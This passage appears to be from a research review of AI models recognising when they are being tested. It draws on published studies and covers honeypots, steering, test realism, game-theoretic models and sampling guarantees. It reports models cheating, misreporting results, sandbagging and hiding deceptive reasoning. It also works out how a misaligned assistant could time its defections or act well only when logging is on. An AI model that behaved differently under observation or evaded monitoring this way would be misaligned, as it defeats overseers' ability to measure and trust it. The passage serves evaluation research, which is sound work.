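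Models' written remarks about being tested can also fail to account for most of a change in behaviour. In Nayan and colleagues' experiment, a hypothetical framing cut a small DeepSeek-R1 model's clear refusals by 5.8 percentage points but raised signs of evaluation awareness in its reasoning by only about 2 points, from 1.7% to 3.9%. Even if every additional response with such a sign would otherwise have been a refusal, more than half of the fall would remain unexplained. The model may have recognised tests without writing about it, or it may have reacted to the word "hypothetical" for some other reason.

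The latest laboratory reports describe rising awareness of being tested. OpenAI's system card (a developer's safety report on a new model) for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, states that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. He thinks GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware, sometimes without saying so. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses awareness as a limit on what fixed tests can reveal. According to the Argentine news site Infobae, the post states that the ability to detect tests grows with every generation of models. More capable models notice inconsistent replies from simulated tools, artificial data, and obstacles that look designed to provoke a particular reaction. A recognition rate measured on last year's model is therefore probably too low for this year's.

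Anthropic also looks for cases where its models are aware of being tested but don't say so. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the procedure in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviews transcripts from an automated audit, and a judge model scores each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a specific choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

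If the judge is right, $q_T$ for these audits is at least 43%, because a model can't act on a test it hasn't recognised. The figure doesn't give $q_D$ or the behaviour gap. A transcript counts the same whether recognition made the model more or less careful. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about the direction or size of the effect, which readers need to adjust their confidence in the results. cheema also finds the system card's wording so confusing that even the prevalence is unclear.

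Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report says models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe, and calls current ways of measuring awareness imperfect. Models may also understand the monitoring they are under better than researchers believe. All of these rates are therefore better read as lower limits on recognition.

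### Changing what a model believes

Comparing runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't can be misleading. Prompts that look like tests are often the most dangerous ones, so the two groups of runs may differ for reasons unrelated to the model's awareness of being tested. Experimenters avoid this by keeping the task the same and changing only the evidence that it is a test.

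In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a honeypot, a task that offers an easy opportunity to cheat. In some runs, peralice added one line at the start of the prompt to tell the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%.

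Such a result puts a lower limit on the behaviour gap. Suppose the line raises the share of runs in which the model thinks it is in a test from $q$ to $q'$, and has no other effect. The failure rate then falls by

$$(q'-q)(b-a),$$

and because $q'-q$ can't exceed 1, $b-a$ is at least as large as the fall. For Fable 5.2 in this environment, that is 27 points. If the model already suspected a test in half of the runs without the line, and in all of the runs with it, the gap would be 54 points, with a cheating rate of 61% in runs it took to be real.

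The experiment covered one environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. Both versions of the task were tests, so 34% isn't an estimate of cheating in real use. Other results in the post suggest that a low cheating rate in honeypots can be misleading. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across peralice's whole benchmark, a third of the rate for the next-best model, Opus 5.5. But in some of the runs that the automatic grader marked as cheating, Fable 5.2 described its solution using numbers materially different from those in its code. It also exploited a flaw in an ordinary programming task that wasn't designed as a honeypot.

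Researchers can also change the belief directly by adding a pattern to the model's internal activity while it runs, which is called steering. Hobbhahn reported that removing evaluation awareness made covert harmful behaviour more common and adding it made such behaviour rarer. For that behaviour, $b$ is larger than $a$, and tests make the model look safer than it is. Nayan and colleagues found the reverse for harmful requests. They steered an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters and gave it 200 prompts from HarmBench. Steering towards "evaluation" raised the share of successful attacks by 7.5 percentage points, and steering towards "deployment" lowered it by the same amount. Random patterns had no such effect.

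The two studies' results don't contradict each other, because the studies covered different models and different kinds of failure. Believing it is being tested can make a model less likely to commit one kind of failure and more likely to commit another, and this can be true of hiding a forbidden action and answering a harmful question. A model may therefore have no single gap between its behaviour in tests and in use, and even the direction of the gap may depend on the kind of failure.

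Explicit framings, such as a statement that the situation is real, have smaller and less consistent effects than the largest figures suggest. In Nayan and colleagues' HarmBench experiment, 21 of the 140 combinations of model and framing showed a statistically significant change in compliance when a language model judged the answers, but only one did when a keyword search was used instead. Under the framing that declared the situation real, the language model classed 12.2% of answers as compliant and the keyword search classed 17.3%. The choice of judge changed the measured compliance rate by about as much as the framing did. Some models changed much more than the average, and in one case compliance fell by 44.3 percentage points.

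Nayan and colleagues are inconsistent about the correlation of −0.79 between detecting tests and resisting changes of framing. The negative sign suggests that models better at detecting tests are easier to sway, but the researchers write in their discussion that these models were the least swayed, even after accounting for model size. If the discussion is right, a large recognition advantage went with a small behaviour gap, at least when the prompt stated the setting explicitly.

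### Six OpenAI models in tests and in real use

None of these experiments includes actual users. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares six models' results in a safety evaluation with their decisions in production, the service that customers use. The evaluation tests how agents respond to warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. Infobae reports that it is called "Respecting warnings" and that the production cases came from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant.

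All six models did worse in the test. Infobae reports that their success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower, so $R_D-R_E$ in the gap identity was between −37.4 and −10.2 points for every model.

The six models clearly suspected a test more often when they were being tested than in real use. They wrote in their reasoning that someone was evaluating them in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, depending on the model, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of cases in real use. If these remarks are taken as a proxy for recognition, the ranges put each model's recognition advantage, the difference between its two rates, between 33.5 and 79.1 percentage points.

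The production rates might be lower for average traffic, because Hsu and Arnesen chose production decisions that resembled the test, and a real warning in the middle of a programming job may look like a planted one. Recognition rates for average traffic could therefore overstate the recognition advantage in the situations that matter most for safety.

### What the model thinks the test is for

Recognizing that it is being tested doesn't seem to be enough to explain the gap in an agent's behaviour. When Hsu and Arnesen told the agent only that it was being evaluated, its success rate didn't change significantly. Telling it the correct objective or an incorrect one changed the rate substantially, in opposite directions.

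The figures that Infobae reports show the same pattern in runs where the models made their own guess.

| What the model took the test to measure | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Respecting warnings (correct) | 61.3% |
| Resisting malicious instructions (the opposite) | 22.8% |
| All runs | 46.1% |

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page, and the agent should ignore them. A model that wrongly expects a test of prompt injection may mistake a genuine warning for the attacker's text. It then ignores the warning as a precaution and fails the test.

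On their own, the figures in the table show only an association, because some versions of the task may be both harder and more likely to suggest the wrong objective. The experiment with stated objectives avoids this problem because the researchers chose what to tell the model. It shows that beliefs about the objective affect the test score, but not that they account for the whole difference from production. Runs with the correct guess scored 15.2 points higher than the average run, which is more than the smallest gap but less than half of the largest. Hsu and Arnesen also found the largest gaps in the models that most often wrote down an incorrect objective, although a pattern across six models is weak evidence.

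Announcing the evaluation had no significant effect, but its effect could have been small even if recognising a test substantially changes behaviour. The models already mentioned a test in most runs, so the announcement could have made the model recognise the test in at most 43% of runs for the least aware model and 16.3% for the most aware. If recognition lowered success by 30 points, the announcement would have lowered it by at most 5 to 13 points. A model told only that it is in a test must also guess what the test measures, and the effects of right and wrong guesses would partly cancel out.

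*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports a similar split for an open-weight model, Qwen3-32B, on the safety dataset FORTRESS. In some runs, the model's reasoning described the prompt as a test of its ability to follow instructions, and in others as a test of its boundaries. Compliance was 24 to 46 points higher when the reasoning described a test of ability. Counting both as "evaluation awareness" would hide this difference, so the paper objects to the common practice of treating awareness as one quantity that testers should suppress.

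The line peralice added to the honeypot fits this account. It stated that the benchmark measured agent behaviour, so it both announced a test and gave Fable 5.2 a hint about the objective. A vaguer line might have had less effect.

OpenAI has published examples of models reasoning about objectives in this way, which it calls "metagaming". In a scenario about falsifying a survey, one model tried to work out which answer to the board would earn the highest final reward. The model used "reward", "grade" and "score" almost interchangeably. OpenAI wants alignment to be the reason models avoid misaligned actions in deployment. A model that avoids such actions to get a good grade may behave differently when it sees no sign of a grader.

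In the gap identity, $a$, the failure rate when a model thinks it is in a test, therefore depends on the test, because it is an average over the model's guesses about the objective. In the OpenAI evaluation, the failure rate was 38.7% with the correct guess and 77.2% with the opposite one. Rewording the test so that more models guess correctly could lower the evaluation risk by tens of percentage points without changing $q_T$ or anything in deployment. So a behaviour gap measured in one evaluation can't be assumed to hold in another.

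### Why test scores don't always flatter

All six models in Hsu and Arnesen's results had a higher evaluation risk than deployment risk. Tests therefore do not always make a model look safer than it is, although discussions of test-aware models often assume that they do. If they always did, the evaluation risk would be a lower limit on the deployment risk, and a developer could allow for models recognising tests by adding a safety margin to every measured failure rate. For these six models, adding a margin would have moved the estimate further from the deployment risk.

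The assumption seems to rest on the idea that a model being tested correctly identifies what the tester is looking for. A model that does so may well get a good score. But if it misidentifies what is being tested, it can adapt its behaviour to the wrong criteria and score lower than it does with users. Either can happen without the model having bad intentions.

Underestimating a model may also lead a developer to retrain it to fix a problem that users don't have, or to release the worse of two candidates. The gaps in the study differed by 27.2 points between models, so two models that were equally good in production could have scored 27.2 points apart in the test.

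It would also be a mistake to assume that tests generally overstate misbehaviour. The study covers one evaluation and one company's models, and describes the match between test cases and production cases as approximate. If the real warnings were clearer than the artificial ones, part of the difference comes from the tasks rather than from models recognising that they are being tested. Fable 5.2's cheating rate moved in the opposite direction, as did covert behaviour in the experiments Hobbhahn described. According to Infobae, OpenAI concludes that test recognition may lead developers to overestimate or underestimate how often a model will misbehave in use.

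Kumari reports that Anthropic's Risk Report also considers sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test of dangerous skills. The model might do this to improve its chances of being deployed, to reduce monitoring, or because people told it to.

### Which terms of the gap identity have numbers

The studies fill in different parts of the identity, and mostly for different models and tasks.

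| Evidence | Recognition in tests, $q_T$ | Recognition in use, $q_D$ | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying transcripts (Nayan and colleagues) | Only combined with $q_D$, as an AUC | Only combined with $q_T$, as an AUC | Measured in separate experiments |
| Internal signs in Anthropic's models on SWE-bench Verified | About 26% | Under 1% | Not measured |
| Audit of Mythos 5.2 (cheema) | At least 43%, if the judge is right | Not measured | Present, but without size or direction |
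| Added line in a honeypot (peralice) | Not measured | Not measured | $b-a$ of at least 27 points |
| Test and production compared (Hsu and Arnesen) | 57.0% to 83.7%, from written remarks | 4.6% to 23.5%, from written remarks | $R_D-R_E$ between −37.4 and −10.2 points |

Hsu and Arnesen's comparison comes closest to a complete measurement because it includes both recognition rates and the total difference in risk. Separating the effect of recognition from the effect of different tasks within that total would also require $a_E$, the failure rate in test runs where the model suspected a test, and $b_E$, the failure rate in test runs where it didn't. The model's written remarks give only approximate values for these rates. If a model recognises a test without saying so, its run is put in the wrong group, and the estimated difference between the groups will usually be too small.

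Multiplying a recognition advantage from one row by a behaviour gap from another would not give a usable estimate. Anthropic's 26% and 1% differ by 25 points, and multiplying that by the 27-point gap from the honeypot gives about 7 points. But the first two figures come from ordinary coding problems, the third comes from a trap designed to tempt a model into cheating, and the models were different.

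## Making tests harder to recognise, and reading the model's internal state

A developer who can't measure both factors in the gap identity can try to bring the recognition advantage, $q_T-q_D$, close to zero. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists three ways to do this: making tests resemble deployment, keeping information about evaluations out of training, and suppressing awareness of being tested inside the model.

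### Replaying real conversations

The most direct way to make a test realistic is to build it from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, researchers at OpenAI replayed ChatGPT conversations from users who had allowed this use of their data.

1. They picked user messages at random from recent conversations with an older model, kept everything up to that message and deleted the rest.
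2. The new model wrote the next reply.
3. Another model graded the replies, and the share of failures became the forecast for the new model.
4. After the release, the same graders went through real traffic to check the forecast.

The new model showed signs of evaluation awareness about as often in the replays as in real traffic, so its recognition advantage, judged by those signs alone, was close to zero.

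For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of failure before they looked at the production figures. Across three releases, forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. Among failures whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 comparable cases, while deliberately difficult prompts did so in 7. But assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as its predecessor worked about as well overall, and the replays were more accurate in only 11 of the 20 categories.

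The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model calls a search tool superficially, as if it were a calculator. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2. To see why such errors occurred, they also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations after its release. Most of the largest errors persisted, so they came from differences between the replay environment and the real service. The replays had matched the message $u$ but not all of the context $c$, such as how tools behaved. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

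Outside testers have no access to private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*) tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. They replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five OpenAI models and predicted production failure rates to within roughly a factor of three on average. The errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of failure most closely tied to agent work, which WildChat hardly contains.

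### Scenarios that need a temptation

Replays show how a model handles situations that users already create. To learn whether a model would sabotage its operator, testers usually have to invent an opportunity. Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic, does this with an "auditor" model that follows a short written outline and plays the users and tools around the model under test.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes two changes that make the scenarios more believable. A classifier checks each of the auditor's moves and sends back any that look implausible to be rewritten. Staff also revised the outlines, adding specific names and places, removing phrases that implied nobody was watching, and making temptations appear later and less conspicuously. On Claude models, the two changes together reduced measured awareness by a median of 47.3%, compared with 37.2% for the classifier alone and 21.7%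 for the new outlines alone.

If $q_T$ in the worked example fell by the same proportion, from 95% to 50%, the evaluation risk would rise from 1.1% to 10.0%. The deployment risk would stay at 19.0%, so the gap would shrink by about half. However, Anthropic relied on what models wrote about being tested, and had no concrete evidence of the effect on recognition that models don't put into words.

Some cues have to stay because the scenario depends on them. For example, a test of whether a model abuses unusual authority must give it unusual authority. Hiding a temptation can also cause a model to miss it. Several models took less initiative in the revised scenarios, and Anthropic's staff found from the transcripts that some had not noticed the opportunity. In the gap identity, missed opportunities lower $b_E$, the failure rate on test inputs that the model takes for real, without making the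 model safer.

*Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) automates the rewriting. A linear probe, a simple formula applied to a model's internal activity, scores how much each prompt resembles real use. A model then rewrites the prompt to raise the score while keeping the task, and a judge compares the answers to both versions. On 371 role-playing tasks, the rewritten prompts made models more honest, so the original tests had overstated deception. The reported fall in deception is 25.49% in one version of the paper and 12.40% in another, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

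OpenAI has also built tests from incidents in which a model misbehaved during long tasks in internal use. Improving a model's performance on these tests led to safer behaviour in production. But the failure rate on these tests is not an estimate of how often a model fails in general, because the situations were chosen from cases where a model had already failed.

### Why a safe test differs from a dangerous situation

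A test of whether a model would cause serious harm must prevent that harm, but a useful deployment must let the model affect the world. So however natural the conversation seems, the model can look for signs that its actions have real consequences. *Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift* points out that this also makes it hard to measure how well a model recognises deployment, because testers would have to deploy it to find out, and they can't safely do that until they know it isn't scheming.

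The argument applies mainly to failures that depend on power over the outside world. A model that would copy itself to another company's server needs a server it can reach, and a sandbox can only imitate one. By contrast, if a model lies to a user about having run a program, the lie is the same text in a replay as in real use.

*Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift* proposes letting trusted people do the exploring. A red team works in some environments that imitate tests and others that have real coding tools, computing jobs and internet access, and tries to tell which is which. The team can also train a classifier on its transcripts, because language models can pick up traces in text that people miss. If neither the team nor the classifier can separate the two kinds of environment, a model of roughly human ability probably can't either.

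The main weakness acknowledged in the proposal is that a model might use those traces to decide where to look next, while the red team explores without them. The proposal also covers only one strategy that a scheming model could use. A reader commented that a misaligned model could wait for a single situation that nobody could fake. If one use in a million is unmistakably real, a billion uses include about 1,000 such situations, and a limit on how well the model can tell tests from real use in typical cases doesn't rule out any of them.

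### A game between a tester and a model

Kovařík and colleagues use game theory to study what an evaluator can learn from a model's good behaviour when that behaviour may be strategic. The evaluator tests one copy of an AI, sees whether it complies or defects, and decides whether to deploy a second copy. The evaluator doesn't know whether the AI is misaligned. In a perfectly realistic test, neither copy knows whether it is being tested. If the evaluator doesn't deploy, both the evaluator and the AI receive 0. After deployment, the evaluator receives 1 if the AI complies and −1 if it defects, and a misaligned AI receives 1 for defecting.

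The coding assistant from their "naïve safety case" gives a larger version, with 1,000 tests, 10,000 uses and even odds of misalignment. The company deploys the assistant only if it sees no insecure code in the tests. A misaligned assistant can't tell tests from use, so it has to choose one probability $p$ of writing insecure code and apply it everywhere. If it gains 1 from each insecure program in use and nothing from secure ones, its expected gain is

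$$(1-p)^{1000}\times 10{,}000\,p,$$

which is largest at $p=1/1001$. The assistant then has a 37% chance of passing, and if it passes, it writes about ten insecure programs.

An aligned assistant always passes and a misaligned one passes 37% of the time, so a clean record lowers the probability of misalignment from 50% to about 27%. The naïve calculation gave a probability below 1 in 20,000. Running more tests doesn't reduce the 27%, because the misaligned assistant lowers $p$ in response and still passes just as often. But with 10,000 tests, it would do less damage, writing about one insecure program instead of ten.

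Since the recognition advantage is zero in this version, the ordinary bound still applies in deployment. A thousand clean tests rule out failure rates above about 0.3%, and the assistant's rate is 0.1%. The strategic analysis explains why the model fails at that rate and shows that the rate depends on the tester's rule.

The results change if the assistant sometimes finds proof that it is being tested or deployed. Its best strategy is then to comply whenever it has proof of a test and defect whenever it has proof of deployment. Kovařík and colleagues show that its best choice without proof depends on the number of tests, its preferences, and how often it finds proof in each setting.

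| How often the assistant finds proof | Its best strategy without proof | Chance of passing 1,000 tests | Insecure programs if deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Defect about once in 1,000 inputs | 37% | About 10 |
| In 1% of uses, never in tests | Always comply | 100% | About 100 |
| In 99.9% of tests, never in use | Defect practically every time | 37% | Nearly 10,000 |

In the second row, the tests reveal nothing, even though none of them can be recognised as a test. With 1,000 tests, waiting for proof is the best strategy once more than about one use in 1,000 contains proof. With 10,000 tests, that threshold falls to about one use in 10,000, so adding tests makes waiting more attractive. In the third row, about one test in 1,000 lacks proof, and the assistant will probably fail that test.

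Making tests more realistic, as Petri does, removes signs of a test, which lowers $q_T$. It does not address signs that appear only in real use, and the game suggests that these can matter more. The essay *Deployment Awareness* reached the same conclusion without the calculation.

Kovařík and colleagues warn against applying results from such simple models directly to reality. The calculation assumes the company notices every insecure program, and the assistant finds its best strategy and follows it consistently. The result also depends heavily on the payoffs. By their formula, if the assistant valued writing secure code in use more than about a thousandth as much as a defection, its best strategy would be never to defect.

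### Strategic classification

Strategic classification is a branch of learning theory in which the people being judged respond to the rule. Suppose a bank wants to lend to everyone whose credit score would naturally be at least 600. Applicants can raise their scores by shuffling debts between accounts, and will pay for a rise of up to 40 points to get a loan. If the bank announces a threshold of 600, everyone who started at 560 or more will reach it, but if it announces 640, only those who started at 600 or more will.

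In general, an applicant with true features $x$ presents the features $x'$ that maximise

$$f(x')-c(x,x'),$$

where $f(x')$ is the benefit of the decision and $c(x,x')$ is the cost of the change. Each published rule then produces a new function, from an applicant's true features to the bank's final decision. Capacity bounds apply to the class of these new functions. If that class has finite VC dimension, a large enough i.i.d. sample of applicants lets the bank choose a rule that performs nearly as well as the best one, after allowing for their responses.

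The standard versions of these bounds assume that the bank knows the cost function, that applicants respond in their own best interest, and that future applicants come from the same distribution and respond in the same way. If the cost function is unknown, the bank needs another way to learn how applicants respond, such as observing them under different rules.

A tester rarely has this knowledge about a test-aware model. The bank can raise its threshold because a large change costs too much. But a model that recognises every test can behave perfectly in all of them without changing how it behaves in use, so no pass mark separates it from a safe model. Volkswagen's cars likewise had to run clean only during tests. In the game, if tests are realistic enough that the assistant can't recognise them, it has to give up most of its defections in use to pass.

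### Estimating recognition with a probe

Probes can measure the recognition rates directly, at least in principle. Srivastava, whose lower bounds apply to testers who see only inputs and outputs, also considers testers who can read the model's internal state. Suppose a probe tries to flag the inputs that the model takes for real. Its sensitivity $\alpha_1$ is the share of those inputs that it flags, and its specificity $\alpha_0$ is the share of all other inputs that it leaves unflagged. The probe's quality is

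$$\gamma=\alpha_0+\alpha_1-1,$$

which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that guesses.

If the model takes a share $p=1-q_D$ of deployment inputs for real, the probe will flag a share $\hat q$ that averages $\gamma p+(1-\alpha_0)$. Testers can solve for $p$:

$$\hat p=\frac{\hat q-(1-\alpha_0)}{\gamma}.$$

In the worked example, $p$ is 95%. A probe with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 86% of deployment inputs, and the formula recovers $p$ from this rate as $(0.86-0.10)/0.80=95\%$.

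Dividing by $\gamma$ magnifies sampling error, so the number of inputs grows with $1/\gamma^2$. Srivastava's theorem states that testers can estimate the whole deployment risk to within $\varepsilon_R$, with probability at least $1-\eta$, if they have

$$m\ge\frac{18}{\gamma^2\varepsilon_R^2}\ln\frac{12}{\eta}$$

random deployment inputs and as many random test inputs. The deployment inputs give the recognition rate, and the test inputs give the failure rates $a$ and $b$. The table uses a margin of five percentage points and 95% confidence.

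| Sensitivity and specificity, each | Probe quality $\gamma$ | Deployment inputs needed for $p$ alone | Inputs of each kind in the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 738 | 39,000 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 1,150 | 62,000 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 2,950 | 158,000 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 18,400 | 987,000 |

The estimate of $p$ is sound, but the proof of the theorem contains an error. Srivastava's correction for the failure rates ignores how many inputs the probe puts in each group. In the worked example, with the 90% probe, it gives $b$ as 7.3% instead of 20%, and $a$ as −0.6%, which is impossible. The estimated deployment risk is then about 6.9% instead of 19.0%, and a larger sample doesn't correct this.

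A correct formula divides by the share of test inputs that the model classifies as real. A smaller share therefore requires more tests, and if the share is zero, the tests contain no information about $b$. A probe can show that a model classifies most deployment inputs as real, but not what the model does with them. Using the value of $b$ from the tests also assumes that the failure rate is the same in testing and deployment.

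Testers who can run the model on random deployment inputs and judge its answers don't need a probe, because 738 judged answers give the same five-point margin by Hoeffding's inequality. The probe is useful when testers have realistic inputs but can't safely let the model act on them, or can't tell whether it failed. Srivastava shows that using a substitute for the deployment distribution, such as old conversations, adds an error of at most the total variation distance between the two distributions, multiplied by $|b-a|$.

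### Whether a probe's accuracy carries over

The formula needs the probe's sensitivity and specificity in deployment, but testers usually measure them on data they have collected and labelled. Suppose sensitivity is 90% on those data and 60% in deployment. In the worked example, the probe would then flag 57.5% of deployment inputs, and the formula would estimate $p$ as 59% when its true value is 95%. Collecting more deployment inputs would reduce the random error in the estimate but would not correct this bias.

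*Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* trained probes to distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. The probes also worked on real-world prompts of both kinds. They classified current deception tests as test-like, which suggests that the model already represents these tests as artificial.

But the labels in such an experiment record where a prompt came from, while the theorem depends on whether the model classified it as a test. The two differ whenever the model misclassifies a prompt, and those are the cases that reveal $b$. A probe might also respond to formatting that the model detects but that doesn't affect its behaviour. Checking a probe on an untrusted model in dangerous situations would require deploying that model. By the safe-to-dangerous argument, the same difficulty applies to every measure of recognition.

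### Suppressing awareness inside the model

Steering can lower $q_T$ without changing the test. If steering made the model in the worked example treat every test as deployment, its evaluation risk would be 20%, slightly above its deployment risk of 19.0%. This works only if steering changes the model's belief about its situation without changing $b$.

In earlier steering experiments, less awareness came with more covert misbehaviour in one case and fewer harmful answers in another. These results may be mixed partly because awareness has several forms. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that compliance differed between runs where the model thought its ability was being tested and runs where it thought its boundaries were being tested. This difference appeared under every steering condition in the study. Suppose the two kinds of run are equally common, compliance is 30 points higher in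 "ability" runs, and steering turns every "boundaries" run into an "ability" run. Overall compliance would then rise by 15 points, even though the model still thinks it is being tested.

Random steering patterns are a useful check, because if they produce the same change, it can't come from awareness. Testers could also steer the model on inputs it already treats as real. If its failure rate changes there too, steering has altered $b$, and the steered test no longer measures the model users will get.

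Developers can instead try to prevent awareness from developing in training, but early attempts have had limited success. Hobbhahn describes researchers who removed every transcript showing evaluation awareness before training a model against scheming. Awareness still rose, although the training run was very small. He also cites Anthropic's report that written awareness increased while it trained Claude Opus 4.5, and ended near the level of Claude Sonnet 4.5 despite a different training procedure.

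Penalising signs that a model is aware of being tested might only make models hide them. Kovařík and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI penalised a model for deceptive reasoning, and the model eventually learned to conceal the reasoning while continuing the behaviour. They expect that training against an internal probe could have a similar effect, although they think methods that read a model's internal state may be harder to deceive than a standard benchmark.

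## Guarantees from random samples of real use

Testers can grade what the model has already done for its users, which removes the need to disguise a test. After a set of interactions is over, they pick some of the records at random and count the failures. Even a model that can detect every test can't adapt to this one, because it gave its answers before anyone chose which ones to read.

### Drawing from a finished file

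Suppose a file holds $N$ records of real use, and $K$ of them contain a failure. Testers draw $n$ records uniformly at random without replacement, so they never draw the same record twice. If $\hat r$ is the share of failures in the sample, then for any margin $\varepsilon$

$$\Pr\left[\frac{K}{N}-\hat r\ge\varepsilon\right]\le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Bardenet and Maillard (2013), in *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement*, trace this result to the same paper by Hoeffding that contains the inequality for i.i.d. data. The right-hand side is the same as in his one-sided bound for i.i.d. data, but here the model's behaviour doesn't have to be i.i.d. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, treat the records as fixed, so the only randomness is the order in which testers see them. The result still holds if the model remembered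 earlier users, changed its behaviour on a certain date or received an update halfway through the file.

If the testers put each record back before drawing the next, their draws would be i.i.d., because a random number generator would pick each one independently from the same file. The failure rate on that distribution would be exactly $K/N$. Without replacement, the draws are dependent, since each failure drawn leaves one fewer in the file. But Hoeffding showed that the expected value of any continuous convex function of the sample total is no larger without replacement than with it. His proof of the bound for independent draws uses an exponential function of the sample total, which is convex, so the bound also holds without replacement.

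In 1974, Serfling improved the bound by replacing $n$ in the exponent with $n/(1-\frac{n-1}{N})$. The change hardly matters when the sample is a tiny part of the file, but it narrows the margin by about 29% when the testers grade half the file.

### Three thousand records out of ten million

If the testers find no failures, an exact calculation gives a much tighter limit than Hoeffding's bound. The probability of a clean sample is

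$$\binom{N-K}{n}\Big/\binom{N}{n}\approx\left(1-\frac KN\right)^n.$$

If a file of 10 million records contains 10,000 failures, a random sample of 3,000 has just under a 5% chance of including none of them. A sample with no failures therefore gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 0.1% on the failure rate, compared with 2.2% from Hoeffding's bound. Even at 0.1%, the file could still contain about 10,000 failures.

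| Failures to rule out in 10 million records | Clean records needed, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10,000 or more | 3,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 30,000 |
| 100 or more | 295,000 |
| 10 or more | 2.6 million |
| Any | 9.5 million |

The model in the worked example fails on 1.1% of test inputs and 19.0% of deployment inputs, so it would produce about 33 failures in 3,000 laboratory tests and about 570 in 3,000 records of real use. A sample of that size can miss rarer failures entirely. OpenAI found calculator hacking in 35.2 of every 100,000 production replies from GPT-5.4. At that rate, 10 million replies would contain about 3,500 cases, but a random sample of 3,000 replies would have a 35% chance of containing none.

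### Complete records, a hidden draw and a good grader

The bound applies only to recorded uses. If 1% of 10 million uses left no record, and the model failed in all of them, the total could be about 110,000 failures instead of 10,000. Records may be missing because of a crash, or because an agent with access to its own logs deleted them. Each record must also contain enough information to judge the outcome. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026), for example, assumes that testers see every agent's full trace (the log of its steps).

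The model must also be unable to predict which records the testers will draw. If an operator decides in advance to inspect every thousandth session and turns on extra logging for those sessions, a model that can detect the logging can behave well only when it is on, as Volkswagen's cars did on the rollers. Testers can prevent this by drawing the sample after the file is closed. They must also draw records without regard to their contents. Testers who pick out suspicious records may find more failures, but they can't use these formulas to estimate the failure rate.

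Finally, the grader has to recognise failures. If it catches only half of them, the upper limit doubles to 0.2%, and if it catches a tenth, the limit is 1%, or 100,000 failures. If the grader always misses one kind of failure, such as a well-hidden flaw in a program, the test gives no upper limit on that kind. Testers can measure the grader's hit rate only on failures they already know about, which are probably easier to spot.

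Published results often omit the details needed to check such conditions. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results in developers' reports. OpenAI's figure came from repeated attempts at one task, while Anthropic's was a count of tasks, each attempted 30 times. If a report gives "0%" without a sample size or a rounding rule, the actual count might not have been zero.

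### Checking as often as one likes

The 0.1% limit also assumes that the testers fixed the sample size in advance. In *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI research agents, the auditors committed to 96 trials before starting. Ninety clean trials would have been enough to rule out a 5% rate with 99% confidence. But the operator of a live service would rather check the results every day and act as soon as they are bad. With ordinary 95% intervals, these repeated checks raise the overall probability of error above 5%.

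A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each moment, with a 95% probability that every one contains the true value. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) constructs sequences that stay valid however often the operator checks the data and whatever rule she uses to decide when to stop. Azuma's inequality, the martingale bound used earlier for tokens and for models with memory, holds only at one moment chosen in advance.

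A bet illustrates why such guarantees are possible. A gambler with one dollar bets against the claim that each check has at most a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, whatever happened in earlier checks. Each check that finds a failure multiplies her money by 10.99, and every other check multiplies it by 0.99. If the claim is true, her money doesn't grow on average, since even at 0.1% the expected multiplier is $0.001\times10.99+0.999\times0.99=1$. By Ville's inequality, she then has at most a 5% chance of *ever* reaching 20 dollars, so an operator who raises the alarm at that point has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one. Two failures within the first 180 checks are enough to trigger the alarm.

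The operator can draw one record at random from each batch of 1,000 as soon as the batch is finished. The chance of drawing a failure then equals the batch's failure rate, regardless of how the failures arose or how the developer reacted to earlier checks. The confidence sequence covers the average of these rates so far. After 3,000 checks, a general formula from Howard and colleagues gives a margin of about 3.8 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for a single sample of fixed size.

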